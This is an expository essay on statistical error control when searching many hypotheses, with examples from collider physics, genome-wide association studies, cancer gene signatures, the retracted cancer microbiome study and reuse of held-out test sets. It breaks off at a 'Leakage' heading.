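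Physicists had fewer places to look for the Higgs because the Standard Model left little about it open except its mass. Given the mass, they could calculate how often the collider should produce a Higgs and how often the Higgs should decay into photons or other particles. They could therefore combine several kinds of decay in a single test and correct only for the range of masses. If they hadn't known the relative rates, they would have had to correct for the choice of decay too, or fit each rate separately, which would also have reduced the significance.

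Physicists had hundreds of models of the particle, but none had given them a reason to look at 750 GeV. They also had an excellent model of the background. "Too few models" is therefore a misleading description of what went wrong in 2015. Strict rules kept both teams from claiming a discovery, and the episode mostly wasted theorists' time.

### Stating prior probabilities

Hooper recalls that even the most enthusiastic supporters of the 750 GeV particle gave it about a 50% chance of being real, while hardly anyone doubted the Higgs. He attributes the difference partly to the stronger evidence for the Higgs in 2012 and partly to prior probabilities, or how likely physicists thought each particle was before they saw the data. As in the search of a wide table, a hypothesis can remain doubtful despite strong evidence if it was unlikely enough to begin with.

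Hooper wants physicists to state their priors as numbers and update them openly. He suspects that otherwise people who dislike a new result quietly lower their priors until they reach the conclusion they already held.

Hooper's own example is an unexplained glow of gamma rays from the centre of the galaxy. He estimates that before anyone had seen it, there was a 5.6% chance that dark matter would produce such a glow and a 10% chance that pulsars, rapidly spinning dead stars, would. If both explanations fit the glow equally well and nothing else does, the probabilities become 36% for dark matter and 64% for pulsars. His advice is hard to follow even in this example, because he had studied the glow since the early work on it and published these priors in 2023 as he remembered them from about 2008.

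The main objection to priors is that they let theoretical bias into the results. Barlow says he wants to know what an experiment found, not what the experimenters believed beforehand. Priors also matter most when data are scarce, which is when physicists most need help. If most theorists share a mistaken expectation, they will demand too much evidence before accepting a real but surprising result. Hooper replies that everyone already finds surprising claims harder to believe, and that this is rational.

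Both sides can have most of what they want if experimenters publish results that don't depend on a prior and readers apply their own priors. Barlow also recommends trying several priors to see whether the conclusion changes.

Lyons accounts for priors by setting a higher threshold for less plausible discoveries. He suggests 3 sigma for the production of single top quarks, which the Standard Model predicts, 5 for the Higgs, 7 for supersymmetry (a theory in which every known particle has a partner), and more than 8 for neutrinos that travel faster than light. These numbers also reflect the look-elsewhere effect and the risk of faulty measurements. Lyons offered them to start a discussion, and another physicist could reasonably choose others. The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox is another reason he dislikes a fixed threshold.

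### Searches without a chosen signal

Some physicists search for any disagreement with the Standard Model rather than for a particular kind of particle. CDF, an experiment at the Tevatron collider near Chicago, sorted its collisions into 399 groups according to the particles they produced and scanned 5,036 mass spectra. ATLAS used 704 groups, kept 686 for its statistical analysis, and examined two quantities in each. A CMS search called MUSiC also covers hundreds of groups.

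Searches this broad should produce many flukes. If each of CDF's 5,036 spectra had a 1 in 740 chance of containing a 3 sigma excess, after correction for the different masses at which one could appear, about seven would contain one by chance. To account for such flukes in MUSiC, the physicists simulate about 100,000 data sets for each distribution to see how often the background alone produces a deviation as large as the observed one anywhere in that distribution. They then simulate the entire search to see how often at least one distribution gives a result as extreme as the most extreme one in the real data.

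None of the three searches found a new particle. Physicists call such searches "model-independent", but they do without a model only for the signal. To simulate the background, physicists need a theory that predicts what hundreds of kinds of collision should look like, and any error in those predictions can look like a discovery. Someone who searches a health survey for unexpected associations has no comparable theory of what an ordinary population looks like.

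Grosso and colleagues simulated a search of 50 groups of collisions, ten of which contained a real signal, to illustrate the advantage of controlling the false discovery rate in this kind of screening. On average, the search found 3.4 of the ten with the Bonferroni correction and 4.9 with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. About 4% of the groups selected with Benjamini-Hochberg contained no real signal.

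### Anomaly detectors that learn from the data

Physicists have begun to use machine learning for these searches. In one approach, they train a neural network to tell real collisions from simulated background. If it succeeds, the real data may contain something new. But a flexible network can overfit and find differences even between two samples of pure background, and these differences would look like a new particle.

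In an ordinary search for a bump, physicists choose the bump's shape and width beforehand, so they can work out how many separate places it could appear in. A network can respond to an excess of any shape, in many variables at once. Its design and training determine how fine a detail it can pick out, but physicists usually can't set this directly or even measure it, so they don't know how many places the network has searched. Gross and Vitells's shortcut doesn't work either, because it relies on a mathematical form that the network's results generally don't follow.

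Physicists can still find the global p-value by training a new network on each of many simulated backgrounds. They would need about ten million networks to reach 5 sigma, which would take a single computer 19 years at one minute per network.

Physicists can also make the network less flexible, which reduces the number of places it can search but may hide a narrow signal. Or they can train it on half the data and test it on the other half. Overfitting then can't inflate the result, but a signal that would reach 5 sigma in the full data typically reaches only 3.5 sigma in half of it. If they try several networks and report the most significant result, they need to correct for that as well.

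### Looking again as data arrive

A collider takes data for years, and the more often physicists check for a signal, the more likely they are to mistake a chance fluctuation for one. Grosso and colleagues consider this effect small at a 5 sigma threshold, but it could grow if machine-learning systems monitor the data continuously. They suggest using e-values, which remain valid however often physicists check the data.

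An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. One can picture it as the money of a gambler who starts with €1 and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that are fair if it holds. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the gambler ever reaches €20 is at most 1 in 20, so reaching €20 justifies rejecting it at a threshold of 0.05, even if the gambler chose when to stop.

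To search 100 masses, the gambler bets one cent on each. If one of these bets grows 5,000-fold and the rest lose everything, the gambler ends with €50, a result that already accounts for searching many places. The gambler must also divide the money before seeing the data, so physicists have to say exactly what they count as "elsewhere".

An e-value requires a definite bet, though, and it is unclear how to construct powerful e-values for a search that specifies no signal. For a fixed data set that physicists can calibrate with simulations, Grosso and colleagues see little reason to abandon p-values.

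### Screen first, then test

For searches without a chosen signal, Grosso and colleagues recommend first screening the data and publishing any anomaly above 3 sigma global as a lead, not a discovery. Physicists should then use the anomaly to define a specific signal and look for it in data not used in the screening. This second search covers far fewer places, so it needs a much smaller correction. Physicists also need to know which collisions led a network to flag an anomaly, because otherwise they can't tell a possible particle from a flaw in the simulated background. The 750 GeV excess, at 2.1 and 1.6 sigma global, would have fallen short of the 3 sigma threshold for a lead.

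Grosso and colleagues also want physicists to apply the 5 sigma threshold to the global significance of a new particle instead of the local one, and to accept 3.5 sigma when they are only confirming a Standard Model prediction. Under this rule, ATLAS could still have claimed the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, but CMS would have needed a local significance of about 5.5 sigma instead of 5.0. Because the significance of a real signal grows with the square root of the amount of data, CMS would have had to collect about 20% more data.

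## Genomics: where searching without a theory did better

Geneticists have no theory comparable to the Standard Model that predicts which parts of a person's DNA affect depression or height, or by how much. For years they made educated guesses about which genes to test, and then they began testing variants across the whole genome. The results are the best evidence against the argument that scientists need a theory before they can learn from data.

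Human DNA is a sequence of about three billion letters, nearly all of them the same in everyone. A genetic variant is a place in the sequence where people differ. In the most common kind, some people have one letter, say an A, where others have a G. Everyone inherits one copy of the sequence from each parent, so a person can have zero, one or two Gs at that place. An association study tests whether, for example, people with more Gs are taller or more often depressed. In the data table, each person is a row and each variant is a column.

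### Candidate genes

When measuring variants was expensive, researchers tested a few at a time, in "candidate genes" they chose by biological reasoning. For depression, the favourite was SLC6A4, which codes for a protein that clears the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. This was a sensible guess because many antidepressants block this protein, and a stretch of DNA that helps control the gene comes in a short and a long version.

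Early studies of the gene were promising, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues proposed that the results varied because the short version makes people more prone to depression only if they go through stressful events. Other researchers cited the paper more than 8,000 times, and many began to look for similar interactions between genes and experience.

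By 2013 researchers had tested almost 200 genes for links to depression, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*. They had pooled the available studies for 26 of these genes, and seven of the pooled results were significant. Chance alone should have produced one or two. But pooling can't remove a bias in what gets published. Among 103 studies of gene-environment interactions from 2000 to 2009, 96% of the new findings were significant, compared with 27% of the attempts to replicate earlier ones.

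The median study in that group had 345 participants. The strongest single variant in a later search of 480,000 people changes the odds of depression by about 4%. Detecting an effect that small with 80% power at a threshold of 0.05 would require about 34,000 participants. With 345, the power is about 6%, so a significant result multiplies the odds that the variant matters by only about 1.2.

In 2019 a group of geneticists gave the candidate genes a much better test. They chose the 18 genes that had each featured in at least ten papers on depression, registered their analysis plan in advance, and used samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. For 16 of the genes, they could identify one variant that most earlier studies had examined. They tested whether these variants were associated with up to eight measures of depression, and whether their effects depended on trauma or poverty.

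They used a lenient threshold of 0.05/16, or about 0.003, which ignored the many ways they had tested each variant. Only one variant passed a direct test, and it changed the severity of symptoms by less than 2%. None of the 512 interaction tests passed, although one or two would be expected to pass by chance. As a set, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. One of them, DRD2, stood out in one sample but not in the other.

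Defenders of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. The geneticists simulated crude measurement and found that even if a coin toss had decided half the diagnoses and half the reports of trauma, they would almost certainly have detected effects large enough for small studies to detect. In the same data, childhood trauma raised the odds of depression by about two-thirds, so the questionnaires clearly captured some real information about both.

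### Testing the whole genome

A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, tests common variants across the whole genome without a hypothesis about which ones matter. Geneticists use a significance threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 with a Bonferroni correction for a million tests.

The million is an estimate of the number of independent tests among the common variants in people of European ancestry. There are many more common variants than that, but neighbouring ones usually pass from parent to child together, so testing one largely tests the others. Neighbouring variants are less closely correlated in people of African ancestry, so there are more independent tests and the threshold is somewhat too lenient.

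Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas had calculated the same threshold in 1996 by assuming that humans have 100,000 genes, with five variants each and two tests per variant. Humans turned out to have about 20,000 genes, but researchers kept using the threshold.

Grosso and colleagues ask whether a new study should also correct for variants that earlier studies tested. The fixed threshold mostly avoids this problem because it corrects for the whole genome, however many variants a study includes.

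A p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a z of about 5.5, so the standard is slightly stricter than the physicists' 5 sigma. Reaching it with 80% power takes about five times as many people as reaching 0.05. For the strongest depression variant, that means about 172,000 people instead of 34,000. No single laboratory could recruit that many, so geneticists pooled their data in large consortia. They also routinely checked their findings in new samples.

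The 2019 test of candidate genes included a check of this kind. The geneticists took the 16 strongest results from a GWAS of depression and tested them in a separate British sample, again at a threshold of 0.05/16. Three passed, within the two to seven they expected given how small the effects are. In the same sample, and for the same measure of depression, none of the 16 candidate variants passed.

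### Why the blind search won

The formula for the share of significant results that are true explains much of the difference. The table compares a candidate-gene study by a biologist whose guesses are right half the time, an extremely generous assumption, with a GWAS in which only one variant in 10,000 matters.

| | Candidate-gene study | GWAS |
|---|---|---|
| Chance beforehand that a tested variant matters | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,000 |
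| Power | 6% | 50% |
| Threshold | 0.05 | 0.00000005 |
| Share of significant results that are true | 54% | 99.9% |

A small sample and a lax threshold can erase the biologist's huge initial advantage, but they don't fully explain why the candidate genes for depression failed. The 2019 study tested the candidates in very large samples, and they still did no better than other genes, so decades of reasoning about brain chemistry had hardly improved the odds of picking the right gene for depression.

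So a theory-free search with strict error control did better than theory-led guessing, which is strong evidence against simply insisting that theory come first. A plausible theory may even have done harm by making weak evidence look convincing.

The search did depend on theory, but of a different kind. Geneticists know that people's inherited variants are fixed at conception, so depression can't have caused them. They also know how neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together, so they can estimate the number of independent tests. They can use this knowledge to predict what the data should look like if no variant is linked to depression, much as physicists use their model of the background.

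Biological reasoning also works better where the biology is simpler. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* examined traits such as blood urate levels and found many of the strongest signals in genes with well-understood roles, some of which a biochemist could have guessed. Even for urate, though, thousands of other variants contributed.

In 2025 the Psychiatric Genomics Consortium reported 697 variants associated with depression, from a study that included more than 680,000 people with the condition. A little candidate-gene research continues. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* reviews studies of whether particular variants change how exercise affects mood. It describes the studies' biological reasoning as plausible, but says any single common variant is unlikely to have a large effect that replicates across studies.

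### Twelve thousand variants for height

Geneticists like to study height because it is easy to measure and strongly inherited. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data* recounts that the first three GWAS of height, with more than 50,000 participants in total, found 54 regions of the genome, most of which nobody had connected with height before. Disappointingly, these regions together explained only about 5% of the variation in height.

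Larger samples remedied this problem. In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022) combined data from 281 studies, totalling 5.4 million participants, and compared the results with those from smaller samples.

| Participants | Variants found | Share of genome near one |
|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 242,000 | 633 | 1.4% |
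| 696,000 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
| 1.6 million | 4,867 | 9.7% |
| 4.1 million | 9,863 | 18.4% |
| 5.3 million | 12,111 | 21.6% |

About 18% of the 1.4 million variants tested passed the threshold individually. Most of these were neighbours of one another, and removing the duplicates left 12,111.

Yengo and colleagues compared their estimates of the variants' effects with estimates from 49,160 Estonians and found a correlation of 0.93. The variants also cluster near genes in which rare mutations cause disorders of skeletal growth. In people of European ancestry, the regions around the variants account for nearly all the influence that common variants have on height. So a search of more than a million columns can return a list that is almost entirely correct.

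Each variant has a tiny effect. Together, the 12,111 variants predict about 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, an average of about 0.003% each. If half the copies of a variant in the population are the version that increases height, an effect of that size means each such copy adds about half a millimetre. The average of the parents' heights predicts a child's height about as well as these variants do, and the two together predict about 54% of the variation.

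Among people of mainly African ancestry, the same variants predict only about 10% of the variation in height. Three-quarters of the participants had European ancestry, and many of the variants are probably just markers for a nearby variant that affects height. The markers work less well in populations where neighbouring variants are correlated differently. Yengo and colleagues estimate that this, along with differences in how common the variants are, could explain up to 84% of the loss of accuracy.

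### From a variant to a mechanism

Geneticists can now predict height from DNA fairly well without knowing what most of the variants do. An association points to a stretch of DNA with many correlated variants. Up to 31% of the height variants lie more than 50,000 letters from any gene. *Exploring the omnigenic architecture of selected complex traits* notes that even after researchers assign a variant to a gene, it is often unclear how the gene affects the trait.

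More data has added little to the general account of how people grow. Yengo and colleagues found the same broad biological categories in data from about 250,000 people as in data from five million. The larger sample did improve predictions of height and the map of genetic variants associated with it.

The best-known attempt to explain why so many variants matter is the omnigenic model, from Boyle, Li and Pritchard's *An expanded view of complex traits* (2017). They noticed that the signals for a typical disease are spread across most of the genome, including near many genes with no obvious connection to the disease. They proposed that a few core genes affect a trait directly, but that genes in a cell regulate one another so extensively that almost any gene active in the relevant tissue affects the core genes a little. In their model, these peripheral genes are so numerous that their small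 effects together account for most of the inherited variation.

Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019) turned this into a formal model in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*. In their model, variants near peripheral genes act by slightly changing the activity of core genes elsewhere in the genome. The core genes themselves contribute so little partly because a variant that strongly disrupts one tends to harm its carriers, so natural selection keeps it rare.

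Critics doubt that distinguishing core from peripheral genes is useful. *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model* (2018) argues that the model may underestimate how complex common diseases are, and that researchers shouldn't design experiments around finding core genes. *Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* points out that there is no clear way to identify peripheral genes or measure their contribution. This is a serious weakness, because if researchers can count any unexpected gene as peripheral, the model rules out very little.

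Some recent work instead predicts what a variant does inside a cell. AlphaGenome, a neural network that Google DeepMind released in 2025, takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changing one of them would alter gene activity in different tissues. This can help researchers choose which of several correlated neighbouring variants is the likely cause. They still have to work out why a change in gene activity would affect height or depression.

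UK Biobank now has far more variables per participant. In 2025 researchers published the full DNA sequences of 490,640 participants, with roughly 1.5 billion variants. Most of these variants are so rare that only a few participants carry each one, so tests of them have little statistical power.

### A false signal of natural selection

A GWAS can also give wrong answers because of ancestry, a problem geneticists call population stratification. Suppose northern Europeans are 2 cm taller than southern Europeans because of their diet, and a variant that does nothing occurs in 60% of northerners and 40% of southerners. In a study with equal numbers of each, carriers are more likely to be northerners, so they are on average 0.4 cm taller than non-carriers. With 100,000 participants, that difference is nearly ten standard errors from zero, so a stricter threshold wouldn't exclude it, and a larger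 sample would make it more significant.

Researchers usually summarise each person's ancestry in a few numbers and adjust for them. This works well enough for finding individual variants, but a small error can remain. Suppose the estimated effect of each of 1,700 variants is still off by 0.01 cm per copy, in favour of whichever version is more common in the north. In a study of 250,000 people, that is only about half a standard error, too small to notice. But if those versions are on average five percentage points more common in the north, a northerner carries an average of 0.1 extra copies of each. Adding up the variants then gives northerners a false genetic advantage of 1.7 cm.

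From 2012, a series of papers reported that genetic variants that increase height are more common in northern Europe than in the south, by more than chance could explain, and concluded that natural selection had favoured tall northerners. Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, list nine such papers, all reporting strong evidence. Most relied on effect sizes from GIANT, a consortium that had combined 79 separate studies with a total of 253,288 participants.

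Berg and colleagues repeated the analyses with effect sizes from UK Biobank, whose participants have much more similar ancestry, and the evidence became weak or disappeared. Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019) independently did the same in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, although some of them had worked on the earlier papers. In one test of whether variants that increase height had recently become more common in Britain, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶⁵ with the GIANT estimates and 0.08 with the UK Biobank estimates.

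The two sets of estimates had a genetic correlation of 0.94, so they agreed very closely by ordinary standards. The small disagreements mattered because they were all in the same direction. Sohail and colleagues found that the GIANT effect sizes, unlike those from UK Biobank, were correlated with the main patterns of European ancestry. When they analysed UK Biobank participants of all ancestries without correction, the false signal reappeared.

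Researchers had taken precautions against this problem. Siblings share their ancestry, so comparing them should remove it, and an analysis of about 17,500 sibling pairs had seemed to confirm selection for height in the north. But a software bug had left the sibling estimates biased by ancestry. The team responsible released corrected figures in November 2018, and the signal disappeared from those too.

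The strict threshold offered some protection. When Sohail and colleagues used only variants that passed 5 × 10⁻⁸, the two sources gave broadly similar results, and the difference between north and south was weaker. Most of the trouble came from adding thousands of variants that had not passed.

### Many genes and few patients

Cancer researchers rarely have half a million participants. They often measure the activity of thousands of genes in a few hundred tumours, which gives a table with far more columns than rows. They look for signatures, sets of genes whose combined activity predicts how long patients survive. If a signature of stem cells, for example, predicts survival, they often conclude that stem cells help drive the cancer.

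In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (2011), Venet, Dumont and Detours tested this reasoning on 295 breast cancer patients. They first tried three signatures unrelated to cancer, taken from studies of laughter after a meal, bullied mice and the position of skin cells on the body. All three significantly predicted survival.

They then compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with random sets of the same number of genes. Twenty-eight of the 47 predicted survival no better than one would expect from random genes, and 11 did worse than the typical random set. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significant predictors of survival.

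These associations arise because tumours whose cells divide quickly are more dangerous, and the activity of more than half of all genes in a breast tumour is correlated with how fast its cells are dividing. Almost any set of genes therefore measures cell division. Larger sets measure it better because the peculiarities of individual genes average out. If each gene has a correlation of 0.2 with cell division and the genes have nothing else in common, the average of ten genes has a correlation of 0.54 with it, and the average of 100 has one of 0.90.

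When Venet and colleagues adjusted for cell division, nearly all the predictive power of both the published and the random signatures disappeared. Some earlier researchers had tried to remove this effect by dropping known cell-division genes from their signatures, but too many of the remaining genes carried the same information.

This is an example of Meehl's crud factor in tumour data. A p-value of 10⁻⁵ was not good evidence for a signature, because 30% of random signatures achieved that too. The useful comparison is with random genes rather than with zero association. Geneticists made the same kind of comparison when they tested whether the 18 depression genes did better than other genes.

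*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that Venet and colleagues tested their three irrelevant signatures on only one group of patients, and that they accepted a link in either direction, whereas a real signature predicts a particular direction. Requiring the right direction would halve the success rate of random signatures, but 77% of the random signatures matched in size to those in a large public collection were significant, and half of that is still far above 5%. Venet and colleagues also repeated their comparison of the 47 signatures on a second group of patients, where an even smaller share beat the random sets convincingly.

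The problem is less severe in some other cancers. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes a test of more than five million random signatures. Only 1,138 predicted survival in each of three groups of patients, and none of those predicted it in a fourth.

### Microbes that were not there

A 2020 study in *Nature* seemed to show that nearly every type of cancer has its own mixture of microbes. The researchers searched 17,625 samples from a public cancer database for microbial DNA and trained machine-learning programs to recognise each cancer from the DNA they found. Most were between 95% and 100% accurate, and some worked on blood samples, which raised hopes of a simple blood test.

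Gihawi, Ge and colleagues became suspicious because many of the microbes were implausible, including some that live only in the sea, in plants or in extreme environments. They reanalysed the data and found two separate errors, which they reported in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings* (2023).

One problem was that most of the "microbial" DNA was human. The original team had discarded sequences that matched the human genome, but the matching was imperfect and left millions of human fragments in a typical sample. They compared the remaining sequences with a database of microbes that did not include the human genome. Many of the bacterial genomes in the database were unfinished drafts that contained stray human DNA, so human fragments matched them. In bladder cancer, the original study reported an average of 560,000 fragments of *Streptococcus* per sample, while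 Gihawi and colleagues found 36.

The other error explains why the programs were so accurate. Hospitals and laboratories process samples differently, so the original team adjusted the counts to correct for this. The adjustment accidentally gave samples of the same cancer similar values, even when the original counts were all zero. The clearest example is Hepandensovirus, a virus that infects shrimp. Only one of the 17,625 samples contained any trace of it, and that sample was not an adrenal cancer. After the adjustment, 71 of the 79 adrenal cancers had the value 3.078874655, while only 77 other samples had a value that low. A program could therefore find 90% of the adrenal cancers by using the adjusted count for a virus that none of them contained. Keeping some samples back for testing could not reveal the error, because the team had adjusted those samples too.

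Researchers could not have found this from a p-value or an accuracy score, but anyone who knew what Hepandensovirus infects had a reason to look further. Biological knowledge was little help in predicting which genes cause depression, but it was very useful for recognising an absurd result.

The original team defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, which reported that updated methods still found distinct microbes in different cancers. *Nature*'s reviewers were not persuaded, and the journal retracted the original paper in June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. Other papers had cited it 610 times by then, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA to cancer* (2024).

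*Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* notes that researchers had downloaded the faulty counts and published findings based on them in at least a dozen other studies. In one, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin had used the counts to predict patients' survival and response to drugs. They explain in *Retraction Note* that they reran their analysis with updated methods, could not reproduce their results, and withdrew the paper.

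Some microbes, such as *Helicobacter pylori* in the stomach, do cause cancer. *Interkingdom microbiome physiology in colorectal cancer* also points out that contamination matters much less in stool, which is full of microbes, than in tumours and blood, where a few stray fragments can outnumber those that were really in the sample.

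## Testing on held-out data

The retracted cancer microbiome paper tested its programs on held-out samples, but the test did not reveal the error. Holding out data is still the most common way to check a pattern that no theory predicted. It reliably exposes overfitting if the test data stay separate from everything used to build the model, but researchers often break this condition without noticing.

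### Splitting and cross-validation

The simplest version has four steps.

1. Divide the cases at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Use only the training set to choose variables, fit parameters and compare models.
3. Settle on one model and stop changing it.
4. Measure that model's error on the test set.

The chance patterns in the test cases differ from those in the training cases, so overfitting the training cases doesn't reduce the error on the test set. That error is therefore a fair estimate of the error on new cases from the same source.

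Splitting the data is wasteful when cases are scarce. The gardener who gave eight plants between 0 and 7 grams of fertiliser could hardly fit a curve to four of them. Cross-validation uses every case for both fitting and testing, but never tests a curve on a case used to fit it. The gardener divides the plants into groups, leaves out one group, fits the curve to the rest, and measures the error on the group left out. The gardener repeats this for every group and averages the errors. The table shows the squared errors for eight groups of one plant each, averaged over many repetitions of the experiment.

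| Degree of curve | Error on fitted plants | Error on left-out plants |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.1 | 68 |
| 1 | 17.3 | 34 |
| 2 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 8 | 57 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,035 |

The error on fitted plants keeps falling as the curve becomes more flexible, but the error on left-out plants is lowest for the quadratic, which has the true shape. Most of the very large error at degree 5 comes from leaving out the plant with 0 or 7 grams, because the curve must then extrapolate beyond the other doses. The straight line does nearly as well as the quadratic on average, so cross-validation will sometimes select the line in a single experiment.

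When someone compares many models by cross-validation and picks the one with the lowest error, its measured error is a little too low because the choice was partly luck. A fair estimate requires cases that weren't used to make the choice. The cross-validation groups also aren't fully independent tests. As Grosso and colleagues explain, the models for different groups share most of their training data, so p-values from the pooled results are slightly wrong.

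### What splitting costs

A test on half the data has less power. If a study has 80% power to detect an effect at a threshold of 0.05, a test on half of its cases has only about 51%.

Using all the data with a stricter threshold can give a better chance of detecting a real effect than holding out half of the data. Suppose a researcher searches 1,000 variables, and one of them has an effect that a Bonferroni-corrected test on all the data would detect 80% of the time. The researcher could instead search half the data at a threshold of 0.05 and test the 50 or so survivors on the other half, with a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests. The chance of detecting the effect would fall to about 53%.

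Splitting the data is a poor choice for a researcher who can count the tests or simulate the whole search. Grosso and colleagues consider simulation the gold standard for physicists when it is feasible, because it uses all the data for both searching and testing. Splitting is most useful when nobody knows how many analyses the researcher might have tried, because the held-out result doesn't depend on that number.

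### Smith's objection

Smith agrees that held-out tests are valuable but denies that they make data mining safe. If 1,000 variables are pure noise, about 50 of them will have a p-value below 0.05 in the first half of the data, and two or three of those will pass again in the second half. A researcher who keeps searching will therefore eventually find something that passes both tests, even if every variable is noise.

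The arithmetic is right, but how much it matters depends on what the researcher does with the second half.

| Procedure for 1,000 noise variables | Expected false positives | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Test all of them on the first half | 50 | nearly 100% |
| Require a pass in both halves | 2.5 | 92% |
| Require a pass in both halves with the same sign | 1.25 | 71% |
| Test the 50 or so survivors on the second half at a threshold of 0.001 | 0.05 | 5% |
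| Test only the strongest survivor on the second half, once | 0.05 | 5% |

Requiring the same sign both times halves the number of false positives, because a noise variable that passes twice is as likely to change sign as to keep it. The last two procedures work much better. If the researcher freezes one model and tests it once at a threshold of 0.05, the chance of a false positive is 5%, whether the search that produced the model covered ten variables or ten million.

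Smith's objection therefore applies to researchers who try again after a failure, or who test many survivors without correcting for it. Readers can't easily rule this out. When Smith ran his stepwise search on nothing but noise variables, the average correlation between predictions and outcomes in the held-out half was zero. But many individual equations predicted the held-out half as well as the half used to fit them, and a reader who saw only one of those equations would have no reason to doubt it.

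He adds that a held-out test can expose a noise variable but can't identify a true one that the search missed. A failed test also gives no indication of where to look next.

### How a test set wears out

Researchers rarely use a test set only once. They test a model, change it in response to the result, and test it again. After enough rounds they have fitted the model to the test set, even if they never trained it on that data.

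Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how misleading a held-out set can be when it is also used to choose variables. They generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no model could average more than 50% accuracy on new cases. They used half the cases for training and held out the other half. An imaginary analyst kept only variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves and was at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The analyst then predicted each case's label by a vote of 500 of these variables. The model was right more than 63% of the time in both the training set and the held-out set.

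The same-sign rule didn't help, because the analyst used it to choose variables. About 500 noise variables met the condition by chance. Each predicted a held-out label correctly only about 50.6% of the time, but because all of them happened to do slightly better than chance, a vote of all 500 was correct about 63% of the time. On fresh data, the model did no better than chance.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a "reusable holdout". The analyst can use the training set freely but can consult the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout, which works as follows:

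1. The analyst asks about some quantity, such as a model's accuracy.
2. The program calculates it on both the training set and the held-out set.
3. If the two values are close, the program returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that they agree.
4. If they are far apart, the program returns the held-out value with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

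The program also adds noise to the cut-off for "close". These techniques come from differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Here they keep the analyst from learning chance patterns in the held-out cases.

Limiting what an analyst learns from the held-out data helps because it limits how many models the analyst can reach. After ten yes-or-no answers about the data, an analyst with a fixed strategy can reach at most 2^10, or 1,024, different models. A Bonferroni correction for 1,024 tests is therefore safe for the next test, however the analyst used the answers. If at most two of 100 answers are warnings of overfitting, there are 5,051 possible sequences of answers, so the correction needs to be only about five times as strict as for ten unrestricted answers.

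When Dwork and colleagues repeated the experiment with Thresholdout, the analyst no longer overfitted the held-out set. But they used looser settings than their proof requires. By their theorem, answering 1,000 questions to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 1.7 million held-out cases, even if the program has to handle only one overfitted model. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of held-out cases, but the number of overfitted models the program can handle grows only with the square of the number of cases. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out this second limit and proposes a program that gives only yes-or-no answers. Both methods need someone other than the analyst to guard the data.

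### A decade of tests on the same photographs

By 2019, researchers had competed for nearly ten years on two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They had tuned their models to score better on the same test images, so many people suspected that part of the progress was overfitting. To check, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They took photographs from the same sources and followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could.

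Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. These are some of the ImageNet results:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

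The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new tests. Later models lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones. If repeated testing had inflated the scores, later models should have lost the most, because they came from more rounds of tuning. On average, each percentage point gained on the old ImageNet test came with 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. Recht and colleagues concluded that scores fell because the new images were somewhat harder, not because researchers had overfitted the old ones.

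Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found out why the new photographs were harder. To match the difficulty of the two sets, Recht and colleagues had asked about ten people whether each photograph matched its label, and chose new photographs that got the same share of yes votes as the old ones. But the new photographs came from a pool that contained more poor ones. A poor photograph that happens to get eight votes out of ten looks like a good one, and more of these ended up in the new set, so the replication had its own selection effect. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 people, the average share of yes votes was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

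One reason so much reuse did so little harm is that the test set was large. ImageNet's original test used 50,000 images, so chance typically shifts the score of a model with 80% accuracy by about 0.2 points. Even the luckiest of 1,000 equally good models would look only about 0.6 points better than it is. Another reason is that researchers saw little more than overall scores, while Dwork and colleagues' analyst checked 10,000 variables one at a time against the held-out labels. The results are reassuring about large, popular benchmarks, but they don't show that a test set of 100 patients would stay reliable after as much reuse.

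### Leakage

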